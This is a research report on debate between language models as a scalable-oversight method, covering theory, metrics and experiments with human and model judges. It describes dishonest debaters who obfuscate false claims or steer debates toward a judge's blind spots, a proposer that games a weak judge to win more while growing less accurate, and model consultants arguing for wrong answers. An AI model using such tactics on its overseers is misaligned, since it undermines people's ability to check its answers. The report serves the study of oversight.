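# Debate between language models: how rounds, judge strength and subject domain affect accuracy

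## How debates between language models work and how their gains are measured

In a debate between language models, several instances of one model, or several different models, argue over a question, and some rule turns the argument into a single answer. Researchers use the term for two procedures. In judged debate, the debaters argue before a separate judge, either a model or a person, who decides the answer. In judge-free debate, each model answers, reads the other answers and revises its own, and then a vote or a consensus rule determines the final answer.

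Judged and unjudged debate have separate origins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed judged debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. Two agents compete for a human judge's verdict, and winning is the reward. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues supported with an analogy from complexity theory. In OpenAI's announcement, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving compared the agents with expert witnesses who argue before a jury. The agents debate during training, and afterwards an agent can state its answer without a debate. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, instead had several model instances debate at the moment of use, with no judge, to get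 better answers in reasoning and factual tasks. Researchers studying "debate" may therefore be testing whether a judge's verdicts become more reliable or whether a group of models answers better than its members would alone.

### Judged debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, the judge picks Bali and Bob wins. Both agents see the question and all earlier statements, they take turns speaking, and the judge reads the whole exchange before deciding. An agent that abandons its answer partway through, for example by switching to Hawaii, loses. A judge who stopped reading after the passport objection might have picked Alaska, which is the intuitive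 reason to allow more speeches.

Researchers have since varied almost every part of the debate format. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) used three-round debates by default and compared two speaking orders. In sequential debate, the second debater reads the first one's speech before replying, and so gets the last word. In simultaneous debate, both write at once and see only speeches from earlier rounds. The debaters could reason privately before each speech, and the judge read only the speeches.

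The choice of sides matters more. Kenton and colleagues mostly assigned them. Each question had a right and a wrong option, and each debater had to defend the option it was given. In their "open debate", one debater defends the answer it would give itself and the other must defend the opposite one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did not assign sides at all. A proposer writes its own solution and argues for it, a critic decides whether to agree or disagree, and the judge rules only on whether the solution is correct. Neither model has to argue for something it would reject, but the two may not disagree, and if the critic wrongly agrees, the judge is left with both models supporting a wrong answer. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studied proposer-critic debate in 2026, forbade its critics to concede, so its judges could learn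 only from the content of an objection, not from the fact that a critic objected.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, give an example of the proposer-critic form in which a program must build a rooted tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, when such a tree exists. The proposer's program tested feasibility only by checking whether *s* was smaller than *n*. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and approved the program. With a critic in the transcript, the judge read that the minimum sum is 2*n* − 1, rederived that bound, and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The smallest possible sum for three nodes is 5, so no such tree exists, and the judge rejected the program.

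### Judge-free debate

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe the usual procedure, which they adopt from Du and colleagues. In round 0, every agent answers the question alone. In each later round, every agent receives the question, its own previous answer and the other agents' previous answers (summarized if they are too long), then writes a new answer. After the last round, the majority answer is taken as the final answer. The agents write at the same time, have no assigned sides and may change their minds freely. The prompt is also cooperative in tone, and the other agents' reasoning is presented in it as "additional advice".

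One of their sample questions is to find the number of guests at which two party venues cost the same. One venue charges a flat $200 plus $5 per guest for food, and the other charges $25 per guest with food included. The equation is 200 + 5*g* = 25*g*, so the answer is 10. Suppose that two of three agents forget the food charge, divide 200 by 25 and answer 8, while the third answers 10. A vote at this point gives 8. In the next round, the two agents may read the third agent's reasoning, notice the missing $5 per guest and switch, so that the vote gives 10. But the third agent may instead see two peers agree on 8 and give in, which makes the group unanimous on the wrong answer.

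Designers can vary which models read which others' answers and how the debate ends. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most systems settle the answer by majority vote, by consensus (nobody disagrees with a proposed answer) or by a judge, and that almost all of them stop after a fixed number of rounds regardless. This report counts any system in which a judge decides the answer as judged debate, even if its designers call it something else.

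### Rounds, judge capability and domain

A round is one cycle in which every debater speaks once, and a turn is a single speech, so three rounds between two debaters make six turns. Papers count rounds differently. Wynn and colleagues run two rounds after a round 0, so each agent answers three times. Elasky and colleagues have the proposer write its solution first and then run two rounds of speeches. Arcadia Alignment counts the critique as one round and the rebuttal as another, though each is a single speech. Extra rounds also add text, and a model may do better simply because it writes more before settling on an answer. Arcadia Alignment checked for this by giving proposers without a critic a thinking budget as long as the longest debate transcript. Few comparisons of short and long debates include such a control.

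Judge capability covers two abilities that are easy to confuse. Solving is how often the judge model gets a problem right by itself, and classifying is how well it tells whether a given solution is correct. In proposer-critic debate, the judge classifies. Elasky and colleagues found that debater models which solved 60–74% of problems alone reached 76–91% accuracy when they only had to check an answer. Part of that rise comes from the yes-or-no format, since a random guess is right half the time when correct and wrong solutions are equally common. Even so, the results show why a judge's solving score is a poor measure of its ability to judge.

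Swapping in a weaker judge while keeping the debaters fixed changes both the judge's ability and the gap between judge and debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used this design, varying only the judge, but also recorded what judges believed before the debate. Those records at least make it possible to measure how far the debate moved each judge, and in which direction.

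Domain is the least precisely defined factor, because it combines the subject of a question with two other properties. One is whether the judge can see everything the debaters see. In a hidden-information task, the debaters see a source text that the judge cannot. The standard example is QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions on long articles, where the judge sees only the passages that debaters quote. In a visible-information task, such as a school mathematics problem, the judge sees everything and is weaker only in ability. Kenton and colleagues tested GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, in both forms, once with an explanatory article that only the debaters could see and once with no article. This comes closer than most comparisons to varying the information while keeping the subject the same.

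Answers also differ in whether anyone can check them. A test suite can show whether a program works, and a grid puzzle has one correct solution. A research plan or a question of values has no such check, and people may still disagree about the answer after hearing every argument. Nearly all the measurements come from checkable tasks, because measuring accuracy requires a known right answer, but Irving and colleagues designed debate mostly for tasks without one. Differences in difficulty also make it hard to compare subjects. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that their logic puzzles were much harder than their programming problems, so a difference in results between the two may not come from the subject.

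### Baselines

The simplest alternative to a judged debate is direct answering, in which the judge model answers the question without help. A gain over direct answering shows that the debaters helped, but not that their arguments did, because a judge may benefit merely from seeing the answers of stronger models. Elasky and Nakasako (2026), in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*, therefore added a condition in which the judge sees the proposed solutions but no speeches, so any gain from debate over that condition must come from the arguments.

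In consultancy, the judge hears one advocate and no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits it to Michael and colleagues (2023), who introduced it as a baseline for debate. The consultant argues for an answer, and the judge may ask it questions. In the usual version, the experimenter assigns the answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges do badly under these conditions, and in the human experiments of Michael and colleagues, many of their errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Kenton and colleagues point out that assigning wrong answers so often makes consultancy a weak baseline. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it chooses. A capable model is usually right, so a judge who simply believes it does rather well, which makes this baseline harder to beat. But when the model is mistaken, the judge hears a confident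 case for a wrong answer and nothing against it.

The choice of baseline can change the measured gain from debate by a factor of almost three. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that human judges were 88% accurate after debates about texts they could not see. The judges were 60% accurate unaided and 78% accurate with a consultant, so debate gained 28 percentage points over the first baseline and 10 over the second. The baseline also affected whether Kenton and colleagues found a gain. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task, but it had little or no advantage over direct answering when the judge could see the whole problem.

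The natural baseline for judge-free debate is a majority vote over independent answers. A vote also uses several answers but involves no exchange, so the difference in accuracy shows what the models gained or lost by reading one another. The two procedures should use about the same amount of compute, but often they do not. Three agents that answer in round 0 and in each of two debate rounds write nine answers in all, while a vote over their first answers uses three, so a debate that beats a vote of three may still lose to a vote of nine. Comparing debate with a single answer from a single model favors debate even more, because it counts any gain from repetition as a gain from debate.

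### Accuracy and its substitutes

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. It is a good measure when the judge chooses between one correct and one incorrect option in random order, where guessing would score 50%. It can mislead in proposer-critic debate, where the judge approves or rejects a single solution, because correct solutions may be much more common or much rarer than wrong ones.

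Four counts describe such a judge. True positives (TP) are correct solutions that the judge approves, and false negatives (FN) are correct solutions that it rejects. False positives (FP) are wrong solutions that it approves, and true negatives (TN) are wrong solutions that it rejects. The measures are then:

- Judge accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- Proposer accuracy = (TP + FN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
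- Balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))
- F1 for correct solutions = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- F1 for incorrect solutions = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)
- Macro-F1 = the mean of the two F1 scores
- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Balanced accuracy averages the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so both groups count equally. The MCC is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

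If a judge approves all of 100 solutions, of which 60 are correct, its accuracy is 60%, even though it doesn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + 0), or 50%. Its F1 score is 120/160 = 0.75 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375. The table compares this judge with two others on the same 100 solutions.

| Judge | Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
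|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60% | 50% | 0.375 | 0 (by convention) |
| Tosses a coin | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% | 50% | 0.495 | 0 |
| Has some discernment | 40 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 60% | 58% | 0.583 | 0.17 |

Accuracy does not distinguish the first judge from the third. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 for this reason, after noticing that consultancy in particular pushes judges to agree with the proposer. But macro-F1 can rise even when a judge gets no better at telling right from wrong. A judge that switches from approving everything to tossing a coin gains 12 points of macro-F1, while its balanced accuracy and MCC do not change. It is therefore safest to read a rise in macro-F1 alongside the two error rates. If the judge approves fewer wrong solutions and as many correct ones as before, it has become better at telling them apart rather than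 just approving less often.

Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's own solutions that are correct, and it can diverge from judge accuracy. A judge that approves everything is exactly as accurate as its proposer, so a better proposer would raise its score with no improvement in judging. A mediocre judge can still help improve a proposer. Suppose that half of all solutions are correct, and that the judge approves 70% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. It is right only 60% of the time, yet 58% of the solutions it approves are correct, up from 50%. Arcadia Alignment argues that, for training, the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. This condition can fail if a proposer under pressure to win finds the mistakes that the judge lets through, so that its win rate goes up while its accuracy goes down.

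## What theory predicts about rounds and judges

Irving and colleagues base their case for judged debate on complexity theory, which classifies computational problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Such a judge cannot finish a task that takes 2ⁿ steps unless *n* is small. The debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move.

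### What each added statement buys

The table shows how the range of questions widens as the debaters make more statements. In each of the first three rows, the judge only has to run one program on one list.

| Statements | Example question | What the judge checks | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Does this program sort this list correctly? | Runs the program | P |
| One | Is there a list that this program sorts wrongly? | Runs the program on the list Alice names | NP |
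| Two | Is there a program of at most 50 lines that sorts every list correctly? | Runs Alice's program on the list Bob names | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows with the question | Can the first player force a win in a turn-limited game of Go? | Checks the moves and counts the score | PSPACE |

P contains the questions that the judge can answer alone. NP contains those where a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, however hard it is to find. In Σ₂P, a "yes" requires a statement from Alice that holds up against every possible reply from Bob. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question and moves it up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, so a round of two statements adds two levels. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount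 of memory and unlimited time. Nobody has proved that these classes differ, though most complexity theorists believe they do.

Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how debate can reduce a huge claim to one small check. In a miniature version, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the two halves, so she gives the correct four below 8 and claims three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice splits it again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the second group. After two more splits, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime. She loses because the judge can check that 15 is divisible by 3.

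Each split halves the range, so sixteen numbers take four splits, and all the numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, which are too many to list, take only 1,000. The judge checks that Alice's subtotals add up and tests one number at the end. The same method works for a long deterministic simulation, where the debaters keep halving the disputed stretch of time until they disagree about one step.

### A judge that sees only a few pixels

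Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained two neural networks as judges. One identified the digit from six randomly chosen nonzero pixels with 59.4% accuracy, and the other from four with 48.2% accuracy. Two debaters saw the whole image, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and took turns revealing a pixel. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits scored higher. The debaters were search programs that tested thousands of continuations on the judge before each move, so they probably came close to perfect play.

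Judge accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies for an image to count as correct. Much of the gain depended on the liar naming its digit in advance. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and could win with any wrong verdict, accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

This is encouraging for the idea that a limited judge can do well, but the setting made the judge's task easier because neither debater could lie about a pixel, whereas a debater in a written debate can make things up. Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels, not with pixels all chosen by a single debater, so it is unclear how much the opponent contributed. The results are also little evidence about longer debates, because the six-pixel judge was more accurate to begin with. Some lies still worked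 well, such as passing off a 5 as an 8, probably because the honest debater could reveal only nonzero pixels and so could never show a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

### What can go wrong

The complexity result assumes that the debaters play perfectly. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the false count, and the fastest known way to count primes takes exponential time. Irving and colleagues therefore call the result an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also choose a judging algorithm to suit each problem in their proof, but real debaters must work with the judge they are given.

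That judge must be right about the last step. If it mistakes 15 for a prime, Alice can win with a false total, and she can steer the debate to 15 by placing her false count there. A judge that errs on one number in a thousand may therefore get far more than one debate in a thousand wrong. Human judges also tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, a problem Irving and colleagues discuss as belief bias. Bob's refutation may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

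A debate may also run out of rounds before it reaches anything the judge can check, just as a player who is losing a long game can drag it out past a limit of 100 moves. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard to settle and successfully defends that admission, though they note that debate becomes useless if this strategy always wins.

Even a faultless judge does not protect debate from obfuscated arguments, a problem that Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts so that one part must be false but nobody can tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product of two large secret primes. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that the number is prime. Her opponent, Bob, can run a fast test which shows that it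 isn't, but the test does not reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. Alice splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Bob knows that she is wrong somewhere, but he has to guess where, and guess again after each further split. If the number has 1,000 binary digits, the smaller factor may have about 500, so if Alice splits the ranges in half each time, Bob has to guess right about 500 times in a row.

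More rounds do not help Bob, because each one only adds another guess. Obfuscation also arose without prompting in the experiments Barnes reported, so the problem is not only theoretical.

### Two repairs

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the need for debaters with unlimited computing power. In their protocols, an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocols treat human judgment as a black box that can be queried. The debaters only predict its answers, while people answer the judge's queries. For a problem that takes *T* steps and *S* units of memory to solve, the basic protocol requires work on the order of *T* log *T* from the honest debater and *S* log *T* from the judge, plus a fixed number of human judgments that doesn't depend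 on *T*. For a contract drafted by a language model, a person would rule on a few sentences, however long the contract is.

An honest debater can rerun such a procedure and find the step that the opponent got wrong, which Bob could not do with the secret primes. But the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a patient person could check, and many real arguments do not come in that form. In the later paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this requirement to making a programmer document how and why every piece of the code works. It is also unsettled how much of the efficiency depends on having an opponent, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents single-prover protocols for the same kind of computation.

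Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, still splits claims but changes who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then chooses one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she has the direction right, she earns a reward proportional to his error. At the bottom level, a human judges one small claim.

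Alice gains very little from a flaw that she cannot locate herself. Suppose she obfuscates with ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice most likely picks a true one, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again, he is off by about 1 point at the next level.

The method also makes an honest prover's task harder, because Bob can give low probabilities to the parts of a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this with a condition called ρ-stability, which requires that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. Their example is a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to fail before they were no longer a majority, which gives ρ = 4. An argument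 that needs all of its 20 subclaims has ρ = 20, since a 1% risk in each can add up to a 20% risk for the whole. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error that three of its authors found in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability differently.

If the prover can answer every subclaim and has a stable way of splitting the problem, it almost always gives the right answer at equilibrium. If no stable split exists, the protocol rejects the prover's argument even when the argument is correct, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safe way to fail.

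Each level of splitting shrinks the honest prover's guaranteed reward by a factor of ρ, and the estimator has to be precise enough to keep a dishonest prover's reward below that. In the theorem's bounds, each extra level multiplies the estimator's work by roughly ρ², or 16 in the drug example. The work also contains a factor of 2³ᵠ for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The most stable arguments rest on many independent pieces of evidence, so this factor is large for them.

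### Why judge-free debate may gain nothing from more rounds

For judge-free debate, which has no last step to check, theorists model how an agent's belief changes as it reads the other agents' answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models each agent as an urn of marbles, each marked with an answer. An agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of its marbles, which is also the chance that the agent will give it. After each round, the agent adds one marble for every answer it has read, including its own.

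Suppose the urn holds *S* marbles and a share *p* of them carry the correct answer. The agent reads *m* answers, of which *C* are correct. Then:

- New belief in the correct answer = (*pS* + *C*) / (*S* + *m*)
- Expected number of correct answers read = *mp*
- Expected new belief = (*pS* + *mp*) / (*S* + *m*) = *p*

Suppose an agent has 10 marbles, 6 of them correct, so its belief in the correct answer is 60%. If it reads five answers, it can expect three to be correct, which gives it 9 correct marbles out of 15, still 60%. It may instead read five correct answers, which raises its belief to 73%, or none, which lowers it to 40%. The agent's belief is a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Adding rounds therefore doesn't change the agents' expected accuracy.

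Debate does not improve the final vote either. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time. After one round in this example, this falls slightly to 67.5%, because all five agents have now read the same set of answers, which may by chance be unusually good or bad. Adding agents helps much more than adding rounds. With 101 independent agents, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that the probability of a correct vote approaches 100% as agents are added, provided that the correct answer is the single most likely one, even if its probability is below one half.

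The middle line of the derivation holds only if each agent reads agents that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. Choi and colleagues give counterexamples in which each agent sees only its neighbors in a line or a ring. If the agents differ, the group's pooled belief may be a martingale even if not every member's belief is.

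A more doubtful assumption is that every answer adds one marble, whatever reasoning comes with it. The urn leaves out cases where an agent reads a peer's solution and notices a forgotten $5 food charge. If agents could reliably recognize good reasoning, right answers would spread more easily than wrong ones, and belief in the right answer would drift upward.

Choi and colleagues looked for such a drift by tracking the average accuracy of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, over five rounds. On commonsense questions it barely changed, from 82.3% to 83.4%. On formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which looks worse than a fair game. They then forced any agent that had reached the right answer to keep it, and the accuracy of the final vote on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. This requires knowing the answers in advance, but it shows how much a debate could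 gain if agents were more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones.

### A theorem in favor of debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion. Their agents grade other models' outputs, but they debate among themselves and settle the grade by consensus or a vote, so this is judge-free debate. Each agent tries to infer the right way of understanding the task, which Hu and colleagues call the true concept, and treats every response as evidence about it. By Bayes' rule, an agent's belief in a concept θ after a round is proportional to

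P(θ) × P(task | θ) × P(response 1 | θ) × … × P(response *n* | θ).

Hu and colleagues derive that, under certain assumptions, accuracy rises in every round and the debate ends up more accurate than a vote on the first answers. They assume that the true concept makes correct answers most likely and fits the task best, that no agent rules out any concept, and that responses are independent once the concept is fixed. They also assume that at least one first-round response is more likely under the true concept than under any other.

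Two of these assumptions separate the theorem from the martingale. In the urn model, an answer is drawn from a belief no better than the reader's own, so reading it does not improve the reader's belief on average. Hu and colleagues assume that a response can carry information about the right approach, and that one such response is present from the start. The second assumption fails on a question that every agent misunderstands.

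The proof has gaps even if its assumptions hold. It shows that a good response makes the next round better than it would have been without that response, but not that the next round is better than the last one. Suppose one response favors the true concept by 3 to 1, while six others each favor a rival by 2 to 1. The formula multiplies the odds on the true concept by 3/64, so the agent becomes much more confident in the wrong one.

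The theorem also does not establish that debate beats a vote, although debate did so in most of Hu and colleagues' experiments. They bound the accuracy of the first vote by the agents' average accuracy plus a correction, which they treat as negligible in large groups. But that correction is the whole benefit of voting, and it grows with the group. For agents that are right 60% of the time, it is 11 percentage points with seven agents and 38 with 101. The theorem therefore only gives a reason why debate might improve the average agent.

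### The majority effect

The formula that Hu and colleagues use builds on *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024). According to Choi and colleagues, that paper also found that debates often converge on the majority opinion, even when it is a common misconception. The formula suggests why. If five agents give the same response, and it is twice as likely under a wrong concept as under the true one, a reader that treats the five as independent multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong concept by 2⁵, or 32. But when the agents are copies of one model that share a misconception, their matching responses are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

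Hu and colleagues concede that their independence assumption may fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases. On JudgeBench, a set of paired answers to grade, their groups of seven agents mostly became all right or all wrong within two rounds, and they stop the debate when a test shows that this pattern has settled. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) found that when three agents built on one model debated, the second round's arguments added little new. Ji concludes that such agents can change their threshold for accepting a claim without gaining independent evidence about it.

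### Predictions

For judged debate, the number of useful rounds should grow with the logarithm of the argument's length. If the debaters halve the dispute each round, an argument of 1,000 steps shrinks to one step in ten rounds, and an argument of a million steps does so in twenty. Accuracy should therefore rise until the dispute is small enough for the judge to check, then level off. The theory gives no reason to expect extra rounds to help when debaters only restate their cases, because restating them doesn't narrow the dispute.

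A weaker judge should need the solution split into smaller steps, which takes a few more rounds. But if the judge fails on even the smallest steps, a dishonest debater can steer toward those failures, and debate may do harm. A judge that can check the whole solution has nothing to gain from debate. The benefit should be largest for judges between these extremes, and smallest on questions where a flaw is easy to suspect but hard to locate.

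The theories of judge-free debate disagree most clearly about hard questions. On questions that a model gets right one time in five, five copies of it typically start with one correct answer. If the theorem of Hu and colleagues describes real debates, the agents' accuracy should rise from 20% with each round. The martingale implies that accuracy should stay near 20%, and the majority effect implies that it should fall.

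## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the source text

Experiments from 2022 to 2024 tested debate on QuALITY with judges who either could not see the story or had limited time to read it. Most used the dataset's harder questions, which careful readers got right but most readers got wrong when they had only 45 seconds to read the text. The experimenters also cut the four answer options to two, the correct one and a tempting wrong one.

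### Arguments that did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for one of the two answers. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with up to three excerpts from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to search a story of about 5,000 words. They took turns at three versions of the task: the story alone, the story with both writers' excerpts, and the story with both writers' excerpts and arguments.

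The workers did best with the excerpts and no arguments. On the largest group of questions, they were 68.0% accurate with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts, and 71.7% with both excerpts and arguments. The order was the same in the two smaller groups. Time pressure was probably not the reason, since pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. About a quarter of the workers who answered a survey said they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments didn't help because the writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the other side's case.

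Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this suspicion in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Professional writers wrote counterarguments to the existing arguments. The 16 judges, the best half of a trial group, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. They answered correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the opening statements and 72.2% after the counterarguments. None of these differences was statistically significant.

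Parrish and colleagues then changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Between the first and second judgments, correct answers now rose from 60.6% to 64.7% when judges saw counterarguments, and almost as much, from 63.3% to 66.7%, when they saw only the story and excerpts. The counterarguments may therefore not have caused the first rise, since more time or more excerpts would explain both.

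These studies are weak evidence against debate because the judges could look for the answer themselves. They are better evidence that such judges are helped by the text of the story and not by what the writers said about it.

### Human debaters and GPT-4 debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge saw only the debaters' speeches, not the story. The software highlighted word-for-word quotes in the speeches. Nineteen people took part as both debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotes, so the two debaters together could reveal up to 1.8% of an average story in each round.

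The judge could ask questions and decided after each round whether to go on. To discourage needless rounds, Michael and colleagues scored judges by the formula

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge extended the session. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops there scores −1.

The experiment had 413 sessions, all with human judges.

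| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, there was no detectable difference. Human debate was the only setting in which the average judge scored higher than someone who answered 50% at the start. In the other three settings (GPT-4 debate, human consultancy and GPT-4 consultancy), the penalties for extra rounds and confident mistakes outweighed what the judge gained from the discussion.

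GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated its engagement with its opponent's arguments 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. It was also bad at deceiving judges, which made consultancy look better than it would with a more capable model. Judges were 87% accurate when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% accurate when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

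The average session lengths do not show whether more rounds help, because judges chose when to stop and probably continued longer on hard questions. The judges' mistakes are better evidence: in 25% of the debates that a judge got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In 8%, the judge had stopped immediately after switching sides. This suggests that people benefit from a second round, but the 25% is only about six debates, and Michael and colleagues do not report how often judges who stopped that early were right.

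The settings are also hard to compare because they were introduced at different times and the group of participants changed during the study. Data collection began in February 2023, but the consultancy baseline was added in June and the GPT-4 debaters in July.

### One speech each, with a trained judge

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, reported that earlier debating models at Anthropic had struggled to engage with their opponents or stay coherent over several rounds. In the new experiment, two copies of a fine-tuned Claude 2 therefore each wrote a single speech without seeing the other's, and a judge model picked a winner.

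Reinforcement learning rewarded the debater for raising the judge's confidence in its answer, while the judge learned to predict the correct answers. Radhakrishnan trained the models on 1,586 questions and tested them on 500 others. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the speeches, stayed at about 67%, so the benefit of the speeches grew from about 6 points to 11.

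That growth came from the judge. The figures pool debaters of every strength, and judge accuracy did not clearly rise with the debaters' skill.

### Three rounds with verified quotes

Khan and colleagues obtained the clear result with model debaters that Michael and colleagues had not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds, writing simultaneously in each. The prompts advised them to make their case in the first round, criticize the opponent in the second and defend themselves in the third. Speeches were limited to 150 words, so a transcript had at most 900. A consultant could write up to 300 words per speech, which gave the judge the same amount to read.

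Software compared each quote with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marked it as verified or unverified. With an early prompt, the model judge gave as much weight to unverified quotes as to verified ones. Khan and colleagues had to give it more explicit instructions before it discounted the unverified quotes.

To make each speech more persuasive, the debater wrote 16 versions, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not read the story, chose the most convincing one (best-of-16 sampling). The judge models were GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B. Such judges tend to favor an answer because of its position, so each model judged every transcript twice, with the answers in both orders. In the main human test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

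| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | At least 89% (estimate) |

Debate's gain in human accuracy over consultancy is more reliable than its gain over no help. Khan and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on the same 47 questions but measured unaided human accuracy on a separate set of 24, so some of the 28-point gain over no help may come from differences between the question sets. The table's figures for model judges also come from 47 questions. In a larger run with 400 questions, debate again beat consultancy for every judge model.

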